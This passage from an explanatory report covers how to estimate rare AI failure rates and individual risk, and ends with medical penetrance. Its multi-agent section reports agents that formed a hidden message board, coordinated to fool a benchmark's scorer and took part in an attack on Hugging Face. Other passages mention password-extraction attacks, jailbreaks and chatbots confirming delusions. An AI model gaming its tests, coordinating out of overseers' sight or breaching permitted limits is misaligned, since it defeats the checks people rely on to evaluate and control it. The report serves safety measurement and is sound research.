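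Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Chance usually makes the forecast somewhat too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The line may also bend beyond the test data, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most worrying cause is a test set that lacks a rare kind of prompt, because the forecast is then too low.

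One study tested this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were unusually strong attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Results on the milder prompts may contain no information about how well the strong attacks work, in which case a better forecasting formula wouldn't help.

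One remedy is to train the model until its highest risk scores follow a line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. But this training can also make the model riskier. Without a safeguard against that, it cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of revealing the password from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent.

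### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Instead of extrapolating, a developer can look harder where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. Suppose that a filter marks 1 per cent of past conversations as risky. The developer replays 10,000 of these and 10,000 of the others, and finds ten failures among the risky conversations and none among the rest. The raw rate is 50 in 100,000, which is far too high because half the sample was risky. Weighting each group by its real share gives:

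0.01 × (10 / 10,000) + 0.99 × (0 / 10,000) = 1 in 100,000

At that rate, a random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain 0.2 failures on average and would probably contain none.

However, finding no failures in the sample of other conversations doesn't show that their failure rate is zero. By the 3/n rule, it could be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would make the overall rate about 30 times the estimate. The method saves effort only if the developer has good reason to think that nearly all failures occur in the risky group. Williams and colleagues suggest the method as a future improvement to deployment simulation.

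The same idea works for a model's answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adjusted the internal activity of five models to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from the altered models. If the real model gives answer x with probability p(x) and the altered one with probability q(x), the estimated chance of harm from k samples is:

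(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 100 times more likely from the altered model than from the original counts as a hundredth of a case. The method generally produced estimates that matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

Direct sampling had already shown that a single answer can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when Angell and colleagues took only its most likely reply to each. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74 per cent of them at least once. Testing a single wording can also miss a real risk. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling, but the most effective of 25 ordinary rewordings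 raised it to 1.5 in 1,000.

Reweighting can't find a behaviour that no sampled situation provokes, because it only changes how much each observed case counts. Angell and colleagues' formula requires the altered model to be capable of every answer the real model could give. They can guarantee this by mixing in the real model, but there is no similar fix for missing situations. For example, old conversations may contain no occasion to misuse a new tool, however heavily a developer samples the risky ones.

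Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst risk among unseen queries. This test was much easier than the one on toxic prompts because they randomly split one pool of reworded requests. Versions of the same request could appear in both parts, and the unseen part was only slightly more than twice the size of the part they used.

Another method, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The researchers start with random prompts, keep the fraction that produces the most severe behaviour and generate variations that are at least as bad. They repeat this until some prompts reach the target severity. If they keep the worst tenth twice and 20 per cent of the last group reaches the target, the estimated probability that a random prompt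 would reach it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500.

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models for extremely long answers and ten of these for repetitive answers. They needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate. Both behaviours come in degrees, so the search can move gradually towards the worst cases, which it could not do for a behaviour that either happens or doesn't. The researchers also used artificial prompts built from random numbers, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

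### When many agents fail together

All these calculations treat failures as separate events, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 resulted from the actions of many agents. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it happened.

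OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to isolate them from one another. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on these found traces of other agents in a shared internal service, and one set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents mainly tried to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could fool it. They organised large projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. One agent became a major coordinator, and nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

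These findings have limits. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

A rare act can become likely in a large group because only one member has to do it. Suppose an attack takes four acts, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing each one when it gets the opportunity. A lone agent has a one in a trillion chance of doing all four. If 1,200 agents each have the opportunity at every stage and share what they find, the chance that at least one does a given act is 70 per cent, and the chance that the group completes all four is about 24 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how tests of lone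 agents could badly underestimate the risk from a group.

The agents' choices also weren't independent, because they were all responding to the same messages. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined it. Counting them as hundreds of separate failures would overstate the evidence about agents in general. For the 3/n rule, a group of communicating agents is closer to one trial than to 1,200.

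### Reproducing the parts of the incident

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (September 2026), Slocum, Palan and colleagues tried to reproduce four acts that contributed to the incident. They built a simplified environment for each act and ran each of several publicly available models in it 64 times.

| Act | How readily it appeared |
|---|---|
| Writing inappropriately to shared systems | Easy to produce; the Chinese model GLM 5.2 left test files in 7 of 64 runs |
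| Asking other agents for help | Hard to produce in every model they tested |
| Sharing solutions and security flaws | Varied greatly between models |
| Using shared flaws to reach outside systems | Very common |

They then gave an automated auditor a general description of each act and had it invent scenarios. It eventually produced all four, but requests for help took so many attempts that they accounted for most of the computing cost. If each attempt has a chance s of success, the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of at least one success is:

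N = log(0.2) / log(1 − s)

An act that appears in half of attempts would need three attempts, while one that appears in 1 per cent would need about 160. Letting another model review earlier attempts and suggest new ones cut the cost of producing requests for help by a factor of 2.2.

Models also asked for help much more often when Slocum and colleagues added a sentence telling the models that they had been trained to collaborate. The rate depended strongly on what other agents seemed to have written, and the researchers don't know what messages the agents saw in the real incident. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to how likely the incident was.

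The reproduction also tested only the separate acts. Each run had one real agent, and any others were simulated, so it didn't test whether a group would combine the acts into an attack. Apollo's precursor tests predicted scheming poorly, so tests of the parts may not predict the whole here either. Slocum and colleagues also knew which acts to look for. They say that standard alignment tests don't measure most of these acts, and that safety researchers hadn't flagged them as especially concerning.

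### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer may know that a behaviour exists but not how rare it is, may know how often it occurs in familiar settings but not in a new one, or may never have thought of it. Each method helps more with some of these problems than with others.

| Method | Known behaviour, unknown low rate | Known behaviour, new setting | Behaviour nobody has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting in a random sample | An upper limit of about 3/n if there are no cases | Nothing, unless the sample includes the setting | A looser limit, if an open-ended audit would notice the behaviour |
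| Extrapolating from the highest scores | A rough forecast for far more queries | A forecast that may be much too low | Nothing, because it needs a score for the behaviour |
| Reweighted sampling | A more precise rate from fewer samples | A rate, if the developer can sample the setting and knows how common it is | No rate until someone defines the behaviour, though a closer look at risky conversations may reveal it |
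| Automated auditing | Proof that the behaviour is possible, but no rate in real use | The same, if the auditor can simulate the setting | Occasional discoveries, if the judge looks beyond a fixed list |

The limit for unnamed behaviour is looser because someone has to notice the behaviour before counting it. In the preregistered test by Williams and colleagues, the limit was roughly 20/n instead of 3/n, partly because they allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and wanted to be 95 per cent confident of detecting them all.

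With 700,000 conversations, the upper limit is about 290 cases per 10 million for an unnamed behaviour and about 43 per 10 million for a named behaviour that never appeared. The real limit could be higher, because calculator hacking is the only evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

The Hugging Face attack involved all three kinds of ignorance. Developers knew that models sometimes break out of their permitted limits, but not how often they would do so in a group that could communicate, and few had thought to test whether agents would ask one another for help. According to METR, OpenAI later said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so an open-ended search of the training records might have revealed the behaviour two months before the attack, without any need to forecast it.

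## Can a score be read as the risk to one person or one conversation?

A model's overall rate of misbehaviour is a reasonable estimate of the risk in one conversation only if the user knows nothing that sets that conversation apart from the rest. Users usually know quite a lot about what they are going to ask. So even if a developer knew that a model misbehaved in exactly 10 of every 100,000 conversations, a user usually couldn't conclude that their own chance of trouble in each chat was 1 in 10,000.

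### Users, conversations, copies and releases

The same events can look rare or common depending on what the developer counts. Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents involved seven test runs, a tiny share of the total, but those runs came from four models, a much larger share of the models the company was testing. Someone running a single task would care more about the share of runs, while the share of models would matter more when deciding whether to trust the next release.

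Rates per user and per conversation can also differ widely. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied 15,555 health conversations between ChatGPT and 754 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model from another company rated each reply from 1 to 7 for safety, and each conversation got the score of its worst reply. Depending on the country, 20.6 to 26.3 per cent of conversations scored 3 or less, which the researchers call high-risk. But 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of users had at least one such conversation.

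These people had an average of about 21 health conversations each. If everyone had had exactly 21, with the same risk each time, about 99 per cent of them would have had at least one high-risk conversation. The real share was much lower, either because many people had only a few conversations or because the same people had high-risk ones repeatedly. The published figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

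A rate per conversation also averages over short and long conversations, and a long one gives a model more chances to go wrong. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots' behaviour in simulated mental-health conversations became more concerning as the conversations went on, especially when the simulated user sought to depend on the chatbot.

### The same average with different risks

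Suppose cases occur independently, at an average of 10 per 100,000 conversations. If everyone has the same risk, a person who has 1,000 conversations has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one case (1 − 0.9999^1000). The table compares this with two invented alternatives in which only some users are at risk.

| Who is at risk | Their rate per 100,000 conversations | Their chance of at least one case in 1,000 conversations | Share of all users with a case |
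|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% of users | 100 | 63.2% | 6.3% |
| 1% of users | 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.0% |

The average is the same in all three rows. If 100,000 people have 1,000 conversations each, there will be about 10,000 cases. If everyone has the same risk, about 9,500 people will have at least one case, and few will have more than one. If 1 per cent of users carry all the risk, almost all of those 1,000 people will have at least one case, with an average of ten each, and nobody else will have any. The number needed to harm is also the same in each situation, because it is calculated from averages.

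A developer can start to tell whether risk is equal across users or concentrated in a few by checking whether the same people have cases repeatedly. If all users have equal risk, someone who has a case in their first 500 conversations has a 4.9 per cent chance of another in the next 500. If 1 per cent of users carry all the risk, that chance is 99.3 per cent. To make this check, the developer has to link conversations to users, which a forecast per 100,000 replies doesn't do.

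Even then, repeated cases have two possible explanations. Some users may have been at high risk from the start, or the first case may have made later ones more likely. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid shows how hard these are to separate, using the example of a student whose confidence rises with each exam passed and falls with each one failed. He models the exams as draws from an urn that starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. The results follow exactly the same statistical pattern as those of students whose abilities differ but never change.

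The same problem could arise when a chatbot repeatedly encourages someone's delusions. The person may already have been vulnerable, or the first conversation may have made them more vulnerable. The developer may not be able to tell which from a record of who had such conversations and when. It would need information about users from before their first such conversation, or an experiment.

### What companies have published

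Published data suggest that risk is far from even, but most of the figures count signs of trouble instead of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often people showed signs of distress or dependence:

| Sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs) |
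| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures describe the people using ChatGPT, not how well it replied, so they don't measure rates of misbehaviour or harm. They may, however, indicate whether the worrying messages are concentrated among a few users. Suppose users send an average of 25 messages a week (an invented figure). If signs of psychosis or mania were spread randomly across messages, about 0.25 per cent of users would show one each week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07 per cent, so each affected user would be sending an average of three or four such messages a week. The same calculation wouldn't work for suicide, because the message figure uses a broader definition than the user figure.

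In August 2026, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* applied the 0.15 per cent to 900 million users and got over 1.35 million people a week expressing suicidal plans or intent. This assumes the share hadn't changed since October 2025, though OpenAI had warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users changed.

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring harm. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own or to actions against their values. The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations, such as some in which Claude confirmed a delusion.

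The researchers also looked for signs that this had happened, such as someone acting on a conspiracy theory or regretting a message that Claude had written for them. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, because people may not realise they have been misled or may never return to say so. The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm.

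Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not users. They calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Those could come from 76,000 people having one each, or from far fewer people having several. The accuracy of the classifier that rated the conversations is also uncertain. Over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Such mistakes could greatly inflate a rate as low as 0.076 per cent.

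The data show differences between topics more clearly. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a smaller user study, found a similar concentration by topic. Physical health was the main subject of under 6 per cent of its conversations, but the study's warning tool flagged 68.8 per cent of the turns in those conversations.

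Some of the best evidence on differences between users comes from Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, looking for emotional cues such as affection or requests for support. For most cues, most users showed them in under 1 per cent of their conversations or not at all. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The figures measure emotional cues rather than harm, and they can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general because the people studied were unusually heavy users.

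The same researchers followed 981 people for 28 days in a randomised trial. Those who used ChatGPT the longest tended to become more emotionally dependent on it and to socialise less. They assigned people to different versions and tasks, but participants largely chose how long to spend, so these problems may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Usage is also uneven among teenagers. OpenAI reported that under 2 per cent of them used ChatGPT for more than three hours straight, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

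### One conversation, several rates

The same advice can carry different risks for different people. A fasting plan may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an ulcer. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety ratings of identical replies fell from 5 to 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable users when evaluators knew the users' circumstances. A gap remained even when the prompts included the details that users said they would disclose.

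Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same pattern in real conversations. They gave their automated judge a profile of each user, built from health information in the person's earlier chats, and had it score the replies again. The judge now rated as high-risk about a quarter of the conversations it had previously rated low-risk. The high-risk share rose most among conversations about fitness, by 26 to 30 percentage points.

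Scores fell about three times as often as they rose, so random variation in the judge's ratings can't explain the result. But reading a list of illnesses might make a judge more cautious about any advice, and the study had no health outcomes to check the scores against.

A user in India who has mentioned a health problem before and now asks about emotional wellbeing could be given any of these rates:

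| Conversations | Share rated high-risk |
|---|---|
| All health conversations in India | 21.5% |
| Those that came after the user had revealed health information | 29.3% |
| The ones among these about emotional wellbeing | 40.7% |
| The same ones, rated with the user's profile | 61.7% |

The last row uses a different rating method, but the first three differ only in which conversations they include. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the reference class problem. Anyone who defines probability as a frequency in a group obviously faces it. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that other interpretations of probability face versions of it, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that switching to degrees of belief does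 not solve the problem, because one still has to decide which objective facts should constrain them.

Dawid illustrates the problem with a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. Karl's risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are sensible, and they will usually differ. A better estimate would combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, but it isn't obvious how to do that.

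Adding more detail about a person doesn't necessarily lead to one true figure for their risk. To estimate the risk that a man called Sam will die within a year, an insurer could look at the death rate among people of the same age and sex, then among those who also smoke, drink and exercise as much as he does. Each added detail can change the rate, and eventually the group shrinks to Sam alone. Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle before then. The same difficulty arises when a doctor applies the average risk for carriers of a gene variant to one carrier.

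Researchers disagree about whether each person has a single true risk. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) assumes that everyone does, even if nobody can observe it, and treats a group's risk as the average of its members' risks. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, rejects the idea, pointing out that equally valid medical models can give the same patient very different risks. Stern argues that there is no unique way to distribute a population's risk among its members.

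Dawid's position lies between these. If a forecaster's probabilities have to match what happens in every group that the available information can pick out, there is essentially one right value for each person. That value depends on what information is available, and usually nobody can compute it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) is more optimistic about predictions for many people at once, but accepts that statistics alone can't solve the problem for one individual. Developers should therefore state which information a risk estimate uses, since different information could give a different estimate.

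One kind of individual risk is easier to define for a language model than for Sam. A developer can keep the weights, settings and conversation so far the same and sample the next reply thousands of times, but an insurer can't rerun Sam's year. The elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues measured are of this kind. They cover only the next reply, though, and don't measure how a person will respond to it or whether it will hurt them.

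### Causes of cases and causes of rates

A developer who looks for the causes of harm by comparing users who come to harm with users who don't can miss the most important one. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the causes of individual cases from the causes of a population's rate of disease. He pointed out that if everybody has the same exposure to something harmful, comparing sick people with healthy ones will reveal only what makes some people more susceptible. In a town where everyone smoked the same amount, such a study of lung cancer wouldn't identify smoking as a cause.

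By the time OpenAI finished rolling out GPT-4o's sycophantic update in April 2025, all users of the standard model had the same version. Comparing users who came to harm with those who didn't might have pointed to loneliness or long sessions and missed the update. To find its effect, OpenAI would have had to compare different versions of the model.

Rose also distinguished protecting the people at highest risk from reducing the causes that affect everyone. OpenAI did both in October 2025. It sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and updated the default model. It estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 per cent across several areas of mental health. An update can therefore prevent many bad replies even if the developer can't tell who would have received them.

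Comparing model versions is also difficult because people may use each one differently. In the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, the high-risk rate rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question. But people used the models at different times, and may have asked about more serious problems as they came to trust ChatGPT.

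Even a strong risk factor may be poor at identifying who will be affected. In medicine, Pepe and colleagues (2004), in *Limitations of the odds ratio*, consider a marker with an odds ratio of 3, meaning that the odds of having the marker are three times as high among people who develop a disease as among those who don't. If 10 per cent of people without the disease have the marker, only 25 per cent of people with the disease have it.

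Suppose 150 of every 100,000 chatbot users will come to a particular harm, and a developer has a warning sign this strong. It will flag about 38 of the 150, along with nearly 10,000 people who won't come to that harm. A flagged user's risk is about 0.37 per cent, compared with 0.125 per cent for everyone else. The warning sign would need an odds ratio of 36 to catch 80 per cent of the cases with the same rate of false alarms.

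Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential generally rose with signs of a user's vulnerability. This is a good reason to test models on vulnerable users and make replies to them safer, but it doesn't mean a developer could use those signs to predict which users will be harmed.

### When one flaw reaches everyone

If failures were independent, the number of failures in a large population would stay close to its average. At a rate of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, a million conversations would produce about 100 failures, usually between 80 and 120. But a company's users often share the same model weights, system prompt and safeguards, so one flaw can affect many of them at once.

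Suppose instead that each new release has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that causes misbehaviour in 1 per cent of conversations, and that a release without the flaw never misbehaves. The average is still 10 in 100,000. But over a million conversations, 99 releases in 100 will produce no cases, and the other will produce about 10,000. The chance of more than 1,000 cases is therefore 1 per cent, whereas it would be practically zero if failures were independent.

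If any two of N conversations have a correlation of ρ, the variance in the number of cases is:

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In this example, ρ is only about 0.01, too small to notice between two conversations, but over a million conversations it raises the standard deviation of the total from 10 cases to 995.

Dawid explains why failures can be independent when the true failure rate is known but correlated when it isn't. Someone who already knows how often a coin lands heads can't use the first 100 tosses to predict the next, but someone who doesn't know has good reason to expect more heads after seeing 75 in 100. Similarly, once a release's true failure rate is known, a failure in one conversation may not help predict a failure in another. Until then, each failure is evidence that the whole release may be worse than expected.

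Testing can reduce this danger. A flaw that appears in 1 per cent of ordinary conversations would almost certainly show up in a test of 1,000 such conversations. The remaining danger comes mostly from shared flaws that tests miss, such as a jailbreak that somebody discovers after release and posts online for anyone to use on any copy of the model.

If the same flaw in a model contributes to several cases of harm, treating each as a separate accident underestimates the chance of more. This may apply to GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report of at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from the model. The newspaper also linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides in 2025, though other AI models were implicated in some of the cases it described. These reports don't establish that a chatbot caused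 any of the deaths, or that the cases shared a cause.

### What a regulator, a company and a user can do with a score

A regulator can use a well-calibrated rate to estimate the total number of cases, however uneven or correlated the risk is. To judge how serious that total is, the regulator also needs to know how many people are affected, how often the same people are affected, and how high the rate is in the worst-affected groups.

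It should also take into account how quickly the developer could detect and withdraw a bad release. Releasing a new model to a small share of users first would help with the flaw in the earlier example, which would cause about 100 cases in the first 10,000 conversations. It would help less with a flaw that appears only after months of use.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model should start with the rates for its own kind of use. For a dating-advice service built on Claude, the rate of about 8 per cent for relationships and lifestyle is a more relevant starting point than an average that includes millions of coding questions. The company's instructions and customers may make its rate quite different, so it needs to measure its own conversations. If it can link them to customer accounts with suitable privacy protections, it can also check whether most of the cases come from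 a few people.

A user can reasonably use scores to choose between two models if the tests resemble what the user plans to do. They can't read a score as their own chance of harm, because it leaves out things they know about themselves, such as an illness or how much they rely on the advice. Telling the model about these may not prevent harm. In the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually given ChatGPT the information it needed to avoid the harm, sometimes in the same conversation.

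## What penetrance means in medicine and why estimates of it differ

Penetrance is the proportion of people with a disease-causing variant who develop the disease. When a genetic test finds such a variant in a healthy person, the doctor has to work out what that proportion means for that one patient. Estimates for the same gene can differ several-fold, largely because researchers find the people they study in different ways.

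A gene is a stretch of DNA, usually one with instructions for making a protein, and a variant is a difference in its sequence. A person's genotype is the set of variants they have, in one gene or in all of them. Their phenotype is what a doctor can observe or measure, such as height, blood sugar or a disease. Penetrance is the probability that someone with a given genotype develops the associated disease by a stated age:

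penetrance at age a = P(disease by age a | genotype)

Expressivity is the severity and form of the condition in those who develop it. If 60 of 100 carriers have kidney disease by age 70, penetrance at 70 is 60 per cent. If some of the 60 need dialysis while others have only slightly abnormal blood tests, expressivity is variable. In *Guidance for estimating penetrance of monogenic disease-causing variants in population cohorts*, Wright, Sharp and colleagues consider penetrance largely meaningless without an age, since carriers who are healthy at 40 may be ill by 70.

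Penetrance is sometimes complete. According to *High frequency of intermediary alleles in the HTT gene in Northern Sweden*, people with more than 39 repeats of a short DNA sequence in the HTT gene always develop Huntington's disease within a normal lifespan, while people with 36 to 39 repeats may not.

Penetrance can also differ greatly between variants of a single gene. Some variants of the gene PRNP cause prion disease, a fatal brain disorder. In *Mortality of Individuals With PRNP Variants Associated With Prion Disease*, Lian, Kotobelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that the E200K variant has a penetrance of 69 per cent by age 80, and cite a lifetime risk of about 8 per cent for V210I. They followed 26 healthy people with V210I for an average of seven years. Two died, both after the age of 90, and public records gave no sign that prion disease was the cause.

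### Why carriers of the same variant differ

In the 2024 presidential address to the American Society of Human Genetics, Gelb (2025) divides the causes into other genes, the environment and chance. Geneticists usually don't know how much each contributes.

Other genes can greatly change a variant's penetrance. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many common variants. *Polygenic background modifies penetrance of monogenic variants for tier 1 genomic conditions* estimates that carriers of a high-risk breast cancer variant have a 13 to 76 per cent probability of developing the disease by age 75, depending on their polygenic score.

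The best-known environmental example is phenylketonuria, in which the body can't break down one component of protein. Untreated, it damages the developing brain, but a special diet can largely prevent the damage. Few other environmental effects are as well established, because studying them takes many people with the same rare condition.

Penetrance varies with age and sex in haemochromatosis, a condition in which the body absorbs too much iron. In *HFE genotypes, haemochromatosis diagnosis and clinical outcomes at age 80 years*, Lucas, Atkins and colleagues (2024) studied people with two copies of the main variant. At an average age of 57, 12.1 per cent of the men and 3.4 per cent of the women had been diagnosed. They estimated that 56.4 per cent of the men and 40.5 per cent of the women would be diagnosed by age 80.

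Estimates of penetrance also depend on which outcome is counted. About 20 per cent of the men with two copies developed liver disease by age 80, compared with 8 per cent of men without the variants, so only part of that 20 per cent is due to the genotype.

The neuroscientist Oskar Vogt coined the terms penetrance and expressivity in 1926, after meeting geneticists in Moscow. They had found that the penetrance of a fruit-fly variant changed when they bred it into different strains. Gelb thinks Vogt missed the importance of this finding, and that people still wrongly speak of a gene's penetrance as one fixed number. In two genes that cause a heart muscle disease, for example, estimates for individual variants range from about 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

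### How the search for carriers changes the answer

Suppose that 1,000 people carry a variant and 100 of them fall ill, a penetrance of 10 per cent. A clinic sees 80 of the ill carriers and 20 of the healthy ones. If its doctors calculate penetrance from their own patients, they will report 80 per cent. This is ascertainment bias, and it follows a simple formula:

observed odds = true odds × (chance of seeing an ill carrier / chance of seeing a healthy carrier)

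The clinic sees 80 per cent of ill carriers but only 2.2 per cent of healthy ones, so an ill carrier is about 36 times as likely to be seen. The true odds of illness among carriers are 1 to 9, so the odds among those the clinic sees are 36 to 9, or 4 to 1. A larger clinic with the same pattern of referrals would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

Biobanks, which hold DNA samples and health records from large numbers of people, let researchers find carriers first and then check who is ill. But their estimates of penetrance can be too low. UK Biobank, for example, recruited volunteers aged about 40 to 70, who were healthier than average. If 50 of the 100 ill carriers in the example had died before recruitment, even a biobank that enrolled everyone else would find only 50 ill people among 950 carriers, or 5.3 per cent.

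*Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* looked for signs that early deaths had left carriers of harmful variants under-represented in UK Biobank. Harmful variants of the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, so early deaths should remove more female carriers than male ones. The study found the variants in 0.34 per cent of women and 0.38 per cent of men, as if about 11 per cent of the female carriers were missing. The difference could be due to chance, and even if it is real, it is too small to explain a several-fold gap between estimates of penetrance.

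Gelb distinguishes familial penetrance from population penetrance. To estimate familial penetrance, researchers start with patients, test their relatives and see how many of those with the variant are ill. To estimate population penetrance, they start with genotypes in a biobank. For diabetes caused by variants of the gene HNF4A, the familial figure is 90 per cent or more and the population figure is 20 to 30 per cent.

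For the gene GCK, the two estimates of how many carriers have high blood sugar are the same. That makes sense if nearly all carriers have high blood sugar, because there would be few unaffected carriers for a clinic to miss.

Estimates of expressivity can be biased too. About 40 per cent of adults with a diagnosis of Noonan syndrome are very short, but only 2 of 21 carriers in two biobanks were.

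Some of the gap between familial and population penetrance may be real. Relatives share other genes and often a way of life, so a carrier from a badly affected family may be at higher risk than a carrier whom researchers find by chance. Both estimates could then be right for the people they describe.

Following healthy carriers over time avoids some of the bias. Earlier estimates for E200K, based mainly on reports of people who had fallen ill, put its penetrance at 96 per cent by age 80. Lian and colleagues followed 99 healthy carriers and would have expected about 27 deaths at those rates, but they found 18. Even under their most pessimistic assumptions, they estimated penetrance at 75 per cent. Most of these people probably took the test because a close relative had died of prion disease, so the figure for carriers in the general population could be lower still.

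### The 2022 biobank study and its critics

In a 2022 JAMA paper, Forrest and colleagues searched for disease-linked variants in 72,434 people from UK Biobank and BioMe, a biobank at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They compared 5,360 variants with diagnoses of 157 diseases. A public database listed these variants as disease-causing, or software predicted that they would disable a gene. Mount Sinai's *Most “Pathogenic” Genetic Variants Have a Low Risk of Causing Disease* (2022) gives the average penetrance as 6.9 per cent. For BRCA1 and BRCA2 the average was 38 per cent, and individual variants ranged from zero to 100 per cent.

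Wright and colleagues argue convincingly that the study included many harmless variants. They re-examined 74 variants the study had linked to maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY), which is inherited. About 14,000 of 50,000 UK Biobank participants carried at least one, which is far too many for a rare disease. The national referral centre for MODY would count only nine of the 74 as disease-causing, and fewer than 50 people carried those. With a longer list of properly checked variants, the estimated penetrance rose from about zero to between 25 and 30 per cent.

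Rare variants also make the range for BRCA hard to interpret. If a variant has only one carrier in a biobank, its estimated penetrance can only be zero or 100 per cent, even if its true penetrance is 38 per cent. The estimates could therefore range widely even if every variant carried the same risk. The average over many such variants would still be about right, but the median would be zero, which is the median Forrest and colleagues found across all the diseases.

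Health records can miss disease too. In *Long-term Penetrance of Disease Variants in Genes Prioritized for Genomic Newborn Screening*, Gold, Zouk and colleagues (2026) studied 82 carriers in a Boston hospital biobank. Diagnosis codes identified 39.0 per cent of them as affected, while a full reading of their records raised this to 59.8 per cent. Nobody had written down one carrier's lifelong aversion to sugar, a classic sign of inherited fructose intolerance.

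Gold and colleagues then added the difference of about 21 percentage points to the 7.7 per cent they had found from codes in UK Biobank, giving 28.4 per cent. This assumes that codes miss as many percentage points of disease among volunteers as among hospital patients. If codes instead missed the same proportion of disease in both groups, the corrected figure would be 11.7 per cent.

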